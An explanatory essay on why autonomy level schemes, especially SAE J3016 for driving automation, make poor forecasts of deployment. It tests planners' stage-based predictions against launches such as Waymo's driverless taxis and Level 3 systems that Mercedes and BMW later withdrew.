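# Why autonomy levels mispredict how automated systems are deployed

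## What an autonomy level describes

An autonomy level is a numbered class that describes how a task is divided between a person and a machine. A typical scale runs from the person doing everything to the machine doing everything, with different divisions of the work in between. A complete set of levels is called a level scheme. The best known is the set of six levels for driving automation, numbered 0 to 5, from SAE International, an engineering association that writes voluntary standards for the car, truck and aerospace industries. Others have written level schemes for aviation and for AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps.

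Engineers wrote these schemes as classifications, so that designers, testers and regulators could use the same words for the same machines. Planners, investors and lawmakers have often read them as a timetable, with Level 2 now, Level 3 in a few years and Level 4 after that. The reliability of such a timetable depends first on what a level describes, which is less than most people assume.

### The ten-point list of 1978

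*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) did much to establish the habit of numbering degrees of automation. The report, from the Man-Machine Systems Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reviewed how people control vehicles and mechanical arms on the seabed from a distance. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could yet build a robot that would cope alone with jobs that differed every time. The practical course was to add a modest computer to a remote-controlled machine and keep a person in charge. The computer would act by itself for short periods, under restricted conditions, while the operator watched, gave new instructions and stepped in when necessary. On one such machine, an experimental arm at the laboratory, the operator could record the moves for unscrewing a nut and dropping it in a box, leave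 the computer to repeat them, and take back control at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

Sheridan and Verplank set out ten ways to divide a job between a person and a computer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later printed a version of the list in a design standard, *Automation* (2003). At the first step, the system "offers no assistance". At the second it presents all the possible courses of action, at the third it narrows them to a few, and at the fourth it suggests one. At the fifth it carries out an action if the user approves, and at the sixth it "allows the user a limited time to veto before executing an action". At the seventh it acts first and always reports afterwards. At the eighth it reports only on request, and at the ninth only when it determines that a report is necessary. At the tenth it acts with no human involvement.

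The list describes who comes up with the options for a single decision, who picks one, who has to agree and who finds out. It doesn't describe how difficult the task is or how well the machine does it. The list was also a set of options for designers to choose from. The FAA told designers to compare manual, partly automated, fully automated and adaptive arrangements before choosing one. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, it advised them to go no further than a system that suggests a preferred option, which is the fourth step on the list. A designer who followed that advice would stay at that step however good the computer became, because the limit depends on the nature of the task.

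A single number per machine can't show how the degree of automation varies between the machine's functions. Sheridan returned to this problem two decades later in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which divided automation into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each function has its own degree of automation, from low to high, so a machine gets four ratings.

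Which of two devices is more automated can depend on the function being compared. A route-planning app gathers and analyses traffic data with no human help and recommends a road, but the driver does the steering. Old-fashioned cruise control works the throttle by itself, but it gathers no traffic data and the driver picks the speed. Parasuraman and colleagues offered the model as a basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far, and they thought the choice mattered because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Shneiderman (2020) later split the single scale differently, into one axis for automation and another for human control, so that a design could rank high on both.

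### The SAE levels of driving automation

The driving scheme went back to one number. It appears in J3016, SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE issued the first version in January 2014 and the latest in April 2021. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) worked on the 2021 revision and published a technically equivalent text under the same title that August. The 2021 text is still current, although the British standards body lists it as under review and ISO/SAE opened a project for its successor in August 2023. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, a study of how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use such schemes, still call J3016 the prevalent one.

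The standard is voluntary. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for it, described it to SAE's editors in 2021 as a convention that "could be other than it is", and defended it as comprehensive and internally coherent. That coherence depends on a few definitions.

The committee used the term "dynamic driving task", or driving task for short, for the part of driving that a machine might take over. It covers everything that someone must do in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic: steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road, recognising what is on it, responding to events, planning manoeuvres such as a lane change, and signalling to other people. It excludes strategic choices about the trip, such as where to go. Fernández Llorca (2021), in *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles*, points out that these choices stay with the user at every level. Even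 a Level 5 car told to take its owner to work would not drive to the beach instead.

A system counts only if it performs its share of the driving task continuously. Automatic emergency braking and electronic stability control intervene only for a moment and leave the driver's job unchanged, so the committee kept them out of the scheme. A car may have a dozen such aids and still offer nothing above Level 0. Product names don't reliably show whether a system counts. The committee excluded "lane keeping assistance" as a momentary aid, whereas Kim and colleagues place it at Level 1 because they use the name for a system that helps keep the car in the centre of its lane.

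Fallback is the response when the system can no longer drive reliably because of a failure, or when the car leaves the conditions for which the maker designed the system. The person or the system must then either carry on driving or bring the car to a stable stop, which the committee calls a minimal risk condition. The car stops on the hard shoulder if there is one and in the lane if there is not. The committee treats driving and fallback as separate abilities. A system may handle all ordinary motorway driving and still have no safe way to stop when a sensor fails.

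Those design conditions make up the system's operating domain ("operational design domain" in the standard), which covers the places, speeds, weather and other circumstances in which its maker means it to work. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the standard, gives the examples of a system for motorway traffic jams and another for a single neighbourhood in good weather.

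The standard includes a flow diagram for assigning a level. The diagram can be restated in everyday words as five yes-or-no questions, and the first "no" determines the level.

1. Does the system continuously steer or control speed? If not, the driver has Level 0, no driving automation.
2. Does it do both at once? If it does only one, as adaptive cruise control does when it keeps a distance from the car ahead, it is Level 1, driver assistance.
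3. Does it also watch the road and respond to everything there, so that the person can stop watching? If not, it is Level 2, partial driving automation.
4. Does it handle fallback itself in every case? If it may need a person to take over, it is Level 3, conditional driving automation.
5. Is its operating domain unlimited? If not, it is Level 4, high driving automation. If so, it is Level 5, full driving automation.

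Autonomy levels combine several distinctions rather than measuring one quantity. Levels 0, 1 and 2 differ in how many controls the system operates. Levels 2 and 3 differ in who watches the road, Levels 3 and 4 in who deals with failure, and Levels 4 and 5 in where the car can go. Kim and colleagues note that the standard itself describes its levels as "nominal rather than ordinal", meaning that they are names and not ranks, but people still use them as a ranking.

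Under the fourth question, a system that reaches safety in most cases but cannot guarantee it in all of them remains at Level 3. Some Level 3 systems can pull over without help when there is a shoulder, but Wendling's counterexample in the interview with SAE was a failure on a bridge without one.

### One commute at three levels

Suppose a car is used for a forty-minute commute that begins and ends on side streets, with a long stretch of motorway in between. On the motorway, the car steers, keeps its distance and overtakes slower traffic by itself. Three makers sell this car, but each expects something different of the person in the driver's seat.

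The first maker requires the driver to watch the road throughout. If a plank slides off a lorry ahead, the driver is responsible for dealing with it, because the system may not react or give a warning. This is Level 2, which included Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise when Wendling discussed them in 2021. Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel, but it used a camera to check that they were paying attention and switched itself off if they were not.

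The second maker's car has a Level 3 system. The person may answer e-mail while the system drives, and the system has to handle the plank. If a radar sensor fails or the motorway is about to end, the system prompts the person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds while they put the laptop away. The person therefore has to stay awake, in the seat and ready to respond.

The third maker lets the person sleep, so it must design the car to bring itself to a safe stop every time the sensor fails and the person does not respond. This is Level 4, even though the car still cannot drive on the side streets and someone will have to drive the last few kilometres. *Driving Automation Definitions* separates the last two cases by why a person drives when prompted. At Level 3 the person must drive to stay safe, and at Level 4 the person may have to drive to reach the destination.

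On most mornings no plank falls and no sensor fails, and a camera on a bridge would film all three cars making the same journey. The cars have different equipment. The second needs to detect and respond to everything in its path, and the third may need a backup power supply so that it can still stop safely if the main one fails. But such equipment can go unused for months. The part of the driving task that separates Level 2 from Level 3, noticing things and responding to them, is also hard to illustrate. Wendling told SAE that her committee tried to show it in the public chart of the levels, with help from professional illustrators, and gave up.

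A vehicle's autonomy level can depend on what someone outside it does. Suppose a vehicle with nobody at the wheel comes up behind a double-parked van, has to cross a double yellow line to get past, and signals an operations centre. A member of staff there can help in two ways, which a pedestrian could not tell apart. If the employee steers the vehicle around the van with a joystick and a video link, that is remote driving, and Wendling classed the vehicle as Level 3. If the employee only sends instructions and the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself, that is remote assistance, and the vehicle is Level 4.

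### Design intent, and features instead of vehicles

Each level in the standard assigns roles to the person and to the system. The standard's scope defines these as the roles each is expected to perform under the system's design, "not necessarily" the ones they actually perform. In the committee's example, a driver switches on adaptive cruise control and stops watching the road. The driver is neglecting the role but still has it, and the feature is still Level 1.

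The clause covers the machine as well as the person. A Level 4 system that drives badly is still a Level 4 system. J3016 sets no maximum crash rate or minimum distance between failures, and as Fernández Llorca observes, it imposes no requirements of any kind, although more and more legal frameworks rely on it. A system's level follows from the maker's account of what the system will do and what it leaves to the user, not from a test of the car. *Driving Automation Definitions* calls this account a promise to the public. Wendling thought that makers had good legal and commercial reasons to keep the promise honest, because a maker that advertised Level 3 and delivered Level 2 would face serious liability, and its competitors would probably expose it.

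A level is therefore a weak guide to ability. A system that can drive across a large city in the rain, but makes a dangerous mistake once in several thousand kilometres and comes with an instruction to watch it at all times, is Level 2. A slow shuttle that follows a few fixed routes around a closed campus, and parks itself when something breaks, is Level 4. Parts of the industry have tried to credit the first kind of system with the informal name "Level 2+", for driver assistance that steers and navigates over much of a trip while the driver must still watch and stays responsible. Wendling rejected the term when SAE's editors raised it, saying "There are no in-betweens!" In her view, a car has not taken over the driving task if somebody has to keep paying attention in case it makes a mistake.

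Under the second clause, a level applies to a feature, meaning one function of the system within one operating domain, and only while that feature is on. A single car may have several features at different levels, so its level at any moment depends on which are on. On the commute above, the driver might begin at Level 0 in the side streets, turn on adaptive cruise control (Level 1) on the ring road, and then add lane centring (Level 2). A traffic-jam feature could take over on the crowded motorway at Level 3, and at the office a parking feature could send the empty car to find a space at Level 4.

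Fernández Llorca calls the belief that levels apply to whole vehicles a common misconception. The level in "a Level 3 car" usually refers to the car's highest-level feature, which may work only on certain roads and for a few minutes of the trip. This shorthand is less misleading for vehicles built to run only without a driver, such as robotaxis, because one feature covers the whole journey. Even then, a high level doesn't mean that the vehicle can also operate at lower ones. Fernández Llorca assumes in his diagram of the terminology that a Level 5 vehicle could also operate at Levels 1 to 4, but the definitions don't require this, and a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals gives its passengers no way to drive it at Level 2.

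## The assumptions that turn a level scheme into a forecast

The SAE level definitions contain no dates and no prediction of which level will reach the market first. Anyone who reads them as a timetable has to get those claims from elsewhere. Turning the levels into a dated forecast requires three assumptions, each of which can be wrong even if the others are right.

### From classes to dates

A set of classes only sorts things. For example, a laboratory can assign every patient to blood group A, B, AB or O, and nobody expects patients to move from one group to the next. A classification is faulty if a case fits no class or more than one.

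Driving levels can be ranked by how much they leave the person to do, with each higher level leaving less. But readers often treat the levels as a ranking of something else, such as difficulty or merit, for which the order may not hold. Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe, social researchers who interviewed developers of self-driving cars, wrote in Technology and Society in 2020 that Level 3 may be harder to engineer than Level 4, because a Level 3 system relies on the person to take over after they have stopped watching. People in the field talk about this as a surprise, but it would be one only if the levels were supposed to measure difficulty.

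A theory of stages adds the claim that an industry passes through the classes in rank order and that each stage helps bring about the next. For cars, the link between stages might be sensors that makers can reuse, driving data from customers' cars, sales that pay for research, or drivers' growing trust. Without such a mechanism, launches that follow the rank order do so only by coincidence.

A dated forecast also assumes how fast levels will arrive and what counts as arrival. A level could count as having arrived when there is a prototype, when a product is on sale in one country or when half the cars on the road have it, and these events may be decades apart. The charts in ERTRAC's *Connected Automated Driving Roadmap* (2019) plot driving levels against the years to 2030. ERTRAC, an advisory council of European companies, researchers and public authorities, meant those years as dates of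 technical readiness, which ranges from a prototype demonstrated in working conditions to a system proven in them, so reading them as dates of sale changes the forecast.

The theory that the levels arrive in order may still be right if Level 4 comes ten years late, but if Level 4 comes before Level 3, the theory is wrong and changing the predicted dates would not correct it. Engineers could still use the levels to classify systems.

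### The four assumptions and their tests

Using a level scheme as a forecast requires four assumptions. Each is a claim about the world, so observations could count against it.

1. Levels arrive in order. Makers deploy Level 2 before Level 3 and Level 3 before Level 4, and the work on each level builds on the one below. A higher level in commercial service before a lower one would count against this, and so would a developer that reached a high level without ever selling a lower one. The right sequence alone would not confirm it, because two unrelated groups of companies could happen to launch in that order.
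2. A system has one level. A planner can mark a car, an aircraft or an AI agent as a point on a chart only if a single number describes it. A machine whose level changes with the road or the function in use would count against this. So would two machines that share a level and little else. Stayton and Stilgoe's pair is Waymo's minivans on public roads in Arizona and the slow shuttles that run on their own track at Heathrow airport, both of which people call Level 4.
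3. People do the job a level leaves them, and drop out as levels rise. The driver watches at Level 2, stands by at Level 3 and is unnecessary at Level 4. Level 2 drivers who look away would count against this, and so would driverless services that need a large staff to help the vehicles.
4. All sectors climb at a similar pace. Sectors that stayed at different levels for decades, with the same technology open to all of them, would count against this. Trains on London's Victoria Line have run automatically since 1968.

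A forecaster doesn't need all four assumptions. A forecast for one industry depends mainly on the order assumption, and the single-level assumption makes it possible to chart that forecast. Estimating safety or jobs from a level requires the assumption about people. The assumption of a common pace matters only when applying one sector's forecast to another.

### Planners who read the levels as stages

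The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, defined five levels of automation, numbered 0 to 4, in its *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles* in 2013, a year before SAE's first version. The agency saw three separate streams of development: crash-avoidance systems inside cars, radio links between vehicles, and self-driving vehicles. To reduce confusion, it proposed treating all three as parts of one "continuum of vehicle control automation". It called the crash-avoidance systems then on sale, or nearly so, "building blocks" for a possible driverless vehicle. It expected Level 3 and Level 4 systems to grow out of Level 2 technology, with closer integration and much better sensors, although it knew of no Level 4 system at the time. The statement sets out a theory of stages and how one would lead to the next, but it does not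 yet forecast a year for any level.

Five years later, NHTSA was more definite. On its web page *Automated Vehicles for Safety*, archived in December 2018, it told the public that self-driving vehicles would join US traffic "by progressing through six levels of driver assistance technology advancements". The page's timeline of "five eras" placed partly automated features, such as traffic-jam assistance, in 2016 to 2025 and fully automated features after that. The only example of a fully automated feature was a "highway autopilot".

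European planners used similar language. ERTRAC's *Automated Driving Roadmap* (2015) started from the Level 0 and Level 1 systems then on sale and proposed a "stepwise approach" to the higher levels. By 2019 ERTRAC expected passenger cars to "evolve level by level" and described them as the main force behind automated driving, because their sales volumes could pay for the technology. *Automated Driving*, a roadmap for the European Union by the European carmakers' association ACEA, also called the systems already on the market building blocks towards driverless cars.

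ARCADE's *Use Cases* (2019), a set of workshop slides, describes two ways to build a Level 4 motorway car. One was to make "slight updates" to a good Level 3 car. The driver could then sleep, but would still have to be aboard because the car could not always park safely by itself. The other was to develop new sensors, new algorithms, and power and data supplies that keep working after a fault. Only this second version could run empty. On these slides, Level 3 therefore led to a kind of Level 4 that could not replace a taxi driver.

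The same planners also recorded exceptions. In 2015 ERTRAC gave driverless vehicles in restricted areas a parallel path, and it summarised another industry group's roadmap that contrasted gradual improvement with a "revolutionary" route straight to the fully automated car. Its 2019 roadmap had separate charts for cars, lorries and urban vehicles, which suggests it didn't expect a common pace even within road transport. European aviation later adopted its own staged timetable, and OpenAI a list of five stages for AI, but using the format doesn't imply a belief that all sectors advance at the same pace. There is plenty of evidence that people assumed an order, but little that they assumed a common pace.

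Members of the public made the order assumption too. In August 2021 a writer at the motoring site Jalopnik argued that Level 2 systems were a dead end. Readers replied that makers had to pass through Level 2 to reach Level 5, and one wrote that "Level 2 gives you the dataset needed for level 5". The site responded in *Lots Of People Seem To Completely Misunderstand The Autonomy Levels* (2021) that levels describe what a system demands of the driver and where it works, not how well it drives, so no company has to go through them in order.

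That answer is correct about the definitions, but it doesn't refute the reader's argument. Whether data from millions of supervised cars is the best way to train an unsupervised one is a question about machine learning and one company's strategy, and the definitions don't settle it. Jalopnik's writer partly conceded the point, accepting that Level 2 cars may be very good at gathering data but preferring to see them as development vehicles rather than products.

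### Four forecasts and the record

Moving every date in a forecast by the same number of years helps to separate a wrong date from a wrong order. If the shifted forecast matches what happened, the forecasters misjudged the speed, which they could have done with any scheme or none. If it still doesn't match, they misjudged the order of events or the form the product would take, and the levels may have contributed to the error.

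Most of the deployment record comes from two developments. In October 2020, Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, opened driverless taxi rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area. Carmakers began offering Level 3 features for slow motorway traffic in Japan in 2021 and in Germany in 2022.

ERTRAC predicted in 2015 that highly automated vehicles, by which it meant Levels 3 and 4, would come to market "by 2020-2025". The forecast was correct as worded, but it gave a wide window, covered two levels, and didn't specify how many vehicles there would be. Almost any order of events would have satisfied it, so its success is no evidence for the order assumption.

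In August 2016, Ford made a bolder promise to have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in service as a taxi by 2021. Its managers had decided to skip the intermediate steps of driver assistance. Ford missed the date, and in October 2022 it and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the company building the driving system. Ford was right that driverless taxis could work, since Waymo was already running them, but wrong about the date and its own prospects. The levels can't have misled Ford into expecting automation to advance one level at a time, because it had rejected that order.

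*Envisioning Automated Vehicles within the Built Environment* (Milakis, 2014), a workshop paper from Delft University of Technology, makes the reverse of Ford's errors. It predicted that NHTSA's Level 3 would arrive in 2020, with drivers handing over control mostly on motorways. The first such cars came a year later, so the six-year forecast was a good one. But the paper's example of Level 3 was the Google car, and by 2020 that project was carrying passengers through city suburbs without a driver. Someone who had classified the project as Level 3 would have expected a private car on a motorway.

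The most instructive case is an expert survey by Steven Underwood of the University of Michigan-Dearborn. He used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately over several rounds and see a summary of the others' answers between rounds. With follow-up polls, he reached about 500 people, many of them engineers contacted through SAE (WardsAuto, 2014). Hardly any respondents thought that any of the systems would never arrive. Underwood took this to mean that every type of automated system would come to market, and he said in the university's article *The road ahead* that the survey's question was "what will happen when".

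According to Underwood's summary in *Automated, Connected, and Electric Vehicle Systems*, the experts expected freeway automation and shuttles in pedestrian zones within five years, highly automated cars in cities in about ten, and something like an automated taxi in fifteen at the earliest. The experts agreed much less about the two later dates. WardsAuto gave the taxi date as about 2030.

The shuttles arrived when the experts had forecast, and Waymo's taxis arrived about ten years earlier than forecast. If by freeway automation the experts meant a car that lets its driver look away on the motorway, it arrived later than forecast and at first worked only in traffic jams. Moving every date by the same amount would not correct the forecast, because the taxis came early and the motorway car came late.

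The experts could answer that their taxi hasn't arrived, because the survey defined it as a vehicle that could travel "to most places without a human onboard" and Waymo's first public service covered part of one metropolitan area. But that definition made the forecast wrong. The experts assumed that a taxi had to go nearly everywhere before anyone could remove the driver, so they expected it to come last. Waymo removed the driver first and kept the operating domain small.

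Here the level scheme is partly at fault. Underwood's report used NHTSA's levels, which put every vehicle that needs no driver in one class, whether it served a single district or the whole country. SAE's scheme splits that class into Levels 4 and 5, so it would at least have given a forecaster a separate category for the local driverless taxis that arrived. NHTSA's timeline of eras fails in a similar way, because Waymo's driverless service began midway through the period labeled partial automation.

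### Templeton's three charges

After fatal crashes involving Tesla and Uber cars, Brad Templeton, a consultant who had advised Google's car project, criticized the levels in *NHTSA/SAE's "levels" of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths* (Robohub, 2018).

He first objected that the levels define a vehicle by what the human does in it, much as people once defined the car as a horseless carriage. He would have sorted self-driving vehicles by where they can drive instead. He is surely right when it comes to city planners, because the streets a vehicle can serve matter more to them than the duties of the person in the front seat. But a driver, an insurer or a court needs to know who was supposed to be watching, and the levels specify that.

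Templeton also argued that numbering the levels amounted to predicting that companies would build them in order. He replied that the systems had arrived in a different order. Driverless prototypes completed a desert race in 2005 and an urban one in 2007, both run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. By his account, the first vehicle deployed commercially was the Navia, a slow shuttle with no driver controls, which would count as Level 4. Tesla's Level 2 Autopilot followed, using entirely different technology, and then Audi announced a Level 3 system for traffic jams.

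The list is good evidence against a strict sequence, though its Autopilot entry is weak. NHTSA had already counted "a few" Level 2 systems in 2013, without saying whether anyone could buy them, so Autopilot may not have been the first. A shuttle at walking pace also doesn't show that a car at motorway speed can skip steps.

Templeton thought the worst fault of the levels was that they made driver assistance look like the foundation of the self-driving car. He recalled that when Google pressed Nevada to pass the first law on self-driving cars, the carmakers told the state the law had nothing to do with them, and the legislators exempted driver assistance. Many carmakers later came to like the idea of a progression because it meant their expertise in driver assistance would give them a lead. Outside the car industry, he wrote, almost every company went directly to a driverless vehicle and barely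 used driver-assistance tools. He named Tesla and Mobileye, a supplier of camera systems, as the exceptions.

Templeton did not claim to have settled this engineering dispute. He granted that self-driving cars use radars developed for driver assistance and that each technology keeps adopting parts of the other. He also did not call people foolish for hoping to turn one into the other. He objected to an official classification built on their view. NHTSA's 2013 policy supports his objection, since the agency listed self-driving vehicles as a separate stream of development and then merged the streams into one scale.

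The claim in Templeton's title is much weaker. He gave the levels a "small, but real role" in the Tesla deaths, reasoning that drivers who think their car is almost self-driving will pay less attention. He cited no study of what the drivers had believed, and he put much of the blame on carmakers.

On his own site, 4brad, he also proposed a replacement. Levels 0 to 2 would move to a separate document on driver assistance, and a short list of operating domains would replace Levels 3 to 5. Level 5 would become something like "all paved roads", and Level 3 would become a domain that the car has to leave while moving, with a person ready to take over at the boundary. SAE would also explicitly retract the numbers. The proposal would remove the appearance of a ladder, but also the single vocabulary that SAE wrote the standard to provide.

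### The Defense Science Board's earlier warning

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reached a similar view in a 2012 report on autonomy in military systems, before either NHTSA or SAE had published a driving scheme. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the board's conclusion that levels of autonomy, though attractive, had been "unproductive" as "a scientific grounding for a developmental roadmap".

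The board also described how people misread such levels, in a passage that Stayton and Stilgoe quote. They took autonomy to mean handing a complete task to a computer, thought that a vehicle operates at a single level, and saw the levels as separate steps of increasing difficulty. These misreadings are close to the assumptions about the human role, the single level and the order, but the board did not list the assumption of a common pace.

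The board's word, "unproductive", was a judgement about usefulness to planners. The board was writing about military systems, and it didn't test whether forecasts had proved false. Its report matters more for its date, because when the driving schemes were written, a prominent panel in the field had already described the misreading that followed.

### The authors' defence

Defenders of the levels can point out that SAE never made the forecast. The 2018 version of its standard stated that the levels do not represent "merit, technical sophistication, or order of deployment". Templeton wrote that SAE, partly at his urging, had added language against reading the numbers as an ordering. On this defence, a planner who treats the levels as successive stages of deployment is misusing a set of definitions.

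Thomas Sheridan, co-author of the 1978 ten-point list, said something similar about his own work. In 2000, as Shneiderman records, he remarked that people had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected". In 2018 he said he had never meant the list to prescribe design, and wrote of "the difficulty, even impossibility" of turning such taxonomies into useful design tools.

The defence succeeds for J3016's definitions, which make no predictions, and nothing in the record of the forecasts shows that they sort systems wrongly. It is less successful for SAE's wording. Stayton and Stilgoe found that the SAE task force had earlier described its contribution as distinctions that provide for "a step-wise progression through the levels". The phrase may refer only to the logic of the categories, but a reader could reasonably take it to mean a sequence.

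Critics reply that the way a scheme is used can mislead people, whatever its authors disclaim. The best evidence is that even specialist bodies presented the levels as a sequence. ERTRAC adopted the June 2018 version of J3016 as the source of its definitions and told experts always to consult the full text, but a few pages later it announced a "progressive step-wise increase of automation levels". NHTSA promised the public a progression through six levels in the same year that SAE denied any order of deployment.

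It is harder to show that the numbers caused the belief. Carmakers had commercial reasons to expect a gradual path, and they had been adding driver aids one at a time for decades. ERTRAC traced its own "evolutionary process" back to anti-lock brakes, which fall outside the levels that count as driving automation. Buyers' confusion also has other sources. Kim and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, before any Level 3 car was on sale there. Related research found that product names containing "auto" instead of "assist" make drivers feel less responsible. Not every developer followed the numbers, either. Templeton recalled that Google's project first aimed at a motorway car that a person would sometimes drive, and then moved to a taxi for a limited area.

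Most likely, the levels gave an official form to an existing expectation. A planner who believed in gradual progress could now draw it as a chart with a standard's name on it, but without the standard's sentence denying any order. If so, a better disclaimer won't help much. Anyone who puts years beside the levels is making some or all of the four assumptions, and has to defend them with evidence about the particular technology and the companies building it.

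## Whether the levels arrive in order

For cars, launch dates can show whether the lower levels reached the market first. Finding out whether work on one level helped produce the next requires looking at which companies built each system and what they built it from.

### The sequence of first launches

| Date | Launch | SAE level |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | The French company Induct begins selling the Navia, a slow shuttle without driver controls | 4 |
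| October 2015 | Tesla switches on Autopilot in customers' cars | 2 |
| July 2017 | Audi announces a traffic-jam feature for its A8 saloon, but never activates it | 3 |
| October 2020 | Waymo opens driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area | 4 |
| March 2021 | Honda begins leasing 100 cars with a traffic-jam feature in Japan | 3 |
| May 2022 | Mercedes begins selling its Drive Pilot feature in Germany | 3 |
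| December 2023 | Mercedes begins selling Drive Pilot in the United States | 3 |
| March 2024 | BMW offers Personal Pilot L3 in its 7 Series | 3 |

The two Mercedes sales dates come from Jones (2024), *Mercedes becomes the first automaker to sell autonomous cars in the U.S.* Some accounts date Drive Pilot to 2021, when the German authority approved it.

Whether Level 2 or Level 4 came first depends on whether the driverless pods at Heathrow count as road vehicles. The pods had carried passengers since 2011, so counting them puts Level 4 first. Otherwise, Level 2 came first. Autopilot made Level 2 famous, but Mercedes had already begun selling a saloon in 2013 that steered and kept its distance at the same time, shortly before the Level 4 Navia went on sale.

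The order of Levels 3 and 4 is clearer: Level 4 came first, which counts against the assumption that the levels arrive in sequence. Waymo was carrying paying passengers on public streets with nobody at the wheel five months before Honda leased the first car that let its driver look away from the road.

The gap was only five months, however, and the order could easily have been reversed. When Audi announced its feature in 2017, Jenkins (2017) wrote in Fortune that the A8 could be "an important stepping stone towards fully autonomous driving", but no customer ever used the feature. According to SlashGear's *Audi Abandons Self-Driving Plans For Current Flagship*, Audi sold the car with the feature switched off and promised to enable it later in countries whose law allowed it. The company gave up in May 2020, explaining in a statement to Autovista24's *Audi A8 will not feature level 3 autonomy*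 (2020) that no legal framework for Level 3 existed and that it could not get such a function approved for a production car anywhere in the world. Motor Authority gave a further reason, repeated from the trade press, which was that Audi's lawyers had warned executives that the company would be liable for a crash while the system was on.

Waymo never sold a Level 2 or Level 3 feature, which is stronger evidence than the launch dates against the assumption that the levels arrive in order. If regulators had been ready in 2017, Audi might have launched its Level 3 traffic-jam feature three years before Waymo's launch, and the dates would fit the assumption much better. But Waymo's system still would not have built on Audi's.

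Tesla's history supports part of the assumption. The company sold supervised driving to the public for years, then used the same line of software to run driverless taxis. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026), an article on Tesla's third-quarter results, reports that the supervised system has 1.74 million active subscriptions, two thirds more than a year earlier, and that the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built taxi, began carrying passengers in Austin on 3 September 2026. DeepRoute.ai, a Chinese supplier, has taken a similar path. *Autonomous vehicles at scale will come within three years* (Ang, 2026) reports that more than 600,000 cars carry the company's driver-assistance system and that it started robotaxi services in three Chinese cities in 2026. Both companies built on Level 2, as the theory of stages would predict, but neither sold a Level 3 car on the way.

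### Driverless fleets in late 2026

*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, paid for partly with $5 billion it had just borrowed. *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the company operates in 15 US cities and wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026. The sources for the plan are unnamed people familiar with it. The 2026 target is demanding because Waymo would have to double its fleet in about ten weeks.

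California requires robotaxi operators to report their trips, so the figures there are better. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, puts that at 50% more than in September 2025. But rides fell 3% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, to 4.08 million, after Waymo had kept its cars off freeways for more than two months. The weekly rate in September was only about 8% above the previous peak in April.

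So far, Tesla, which started at Level 2, has a much smaller driverless service than Waymo, which skipped that level. By the end of September, Tesla's taxis had covered nearly 3.2 million kilometres without a driver since the service began. Waymo's cars drove about 54 million kilometres in California in the third quarter alone, though Tesla's total is growing fast.

The largest driverless fleet in these reports carries goods. Neolix, a Beijing company founded in 2018, told Ang that it had more than 32,000 Level 4 delivery vans, about eight times as many vehicles as Waymo, and permits in over 300 Chinese cities and regions. Like Waymo's taxis, the vans reached Level 4 without an earlier Level 3 product.

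No Level 3 fleet has ever reached this scale. Honda stopped at 100 leased cars. In April 2024, four months after Mercedes put Drive Pilot on sale in the United States, Jones obtained records from California's vehicle department showing 65 equipped cars for sale in the state and one sold. That was too early to measure demand, and the count left out Nevada and Germany. But two years later Mercedes judged the system not worth continuing in its existing form.

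### Mercedes, BMW and Stellantis withdraw

Mercedes confirmed in January 2026 that the facelifted S-Class would not have Drive Pilot. Spokesman Tobias Mueller said the company did not want to offer a system without much benefit to customers, and that a better one would follow in two or three years (Dnistran, *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*).

BMW followed within weeks. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) relayed a German press report that the company would drop Personal Pilot L3 with the April 2026 facelift of the 7 Series, two years after introducing it. According to heise's *Autonomous Driving*, BMW cited limited customer benefit and a lack of demand.

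Stellantis, whose brands include Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, withdrew even earlier. In February 2025 it presented a Level 3 system as ready for deployment. By August, three people familiar with the programme had told Reuters that the company had shelved it because of high costs, technical difficulties and doubts about demand (*Stellantis shelves Level 3 driver-assistance program as it downscales software ambitions*, 2025). Stellantis confirmed that it had not launched the system, but said that the technology was "available and ready to be deployed" and that the market for it was limited.

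Both German makers sold Level 3 systems, then replaced them with more capable driver assistance at Level 2 because customers preferred it. If the levels are stages reached in order, this return to a lower level is harder to explain than a delay in reaching the next one.

### Why Level 3 stalled

The driver is usually to blame for a crash at Level 2, but at Level 3 the carmaker answers for what the car does while the feature is on, because it has told the driver that it is safe to look away. S&P Global, which forecasts car sales, considers this transfer of liability the main reason the two levels have fared so differently.

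A maker that is responsible whenever its system is driving has a strong reason to restrict the system to easy conditions. BMW's system worked only on motorways with physically separated carriageways and at up to 60 km/h. Mercedes started with a similar limit in Germany and raised it to 95 km/h at the end of 2024. In the United States, its Drive Pilot system worked only below 40 mph (64 km/h), in heavy traffic, by day and in good weather, on selected freeways in California and Nevada. Regulators also contributed to these limits. The international rules for Level 3 now allow 130 km/h, but S&P Global found that only a few countries, including Germany, had written the higher limit into national law.

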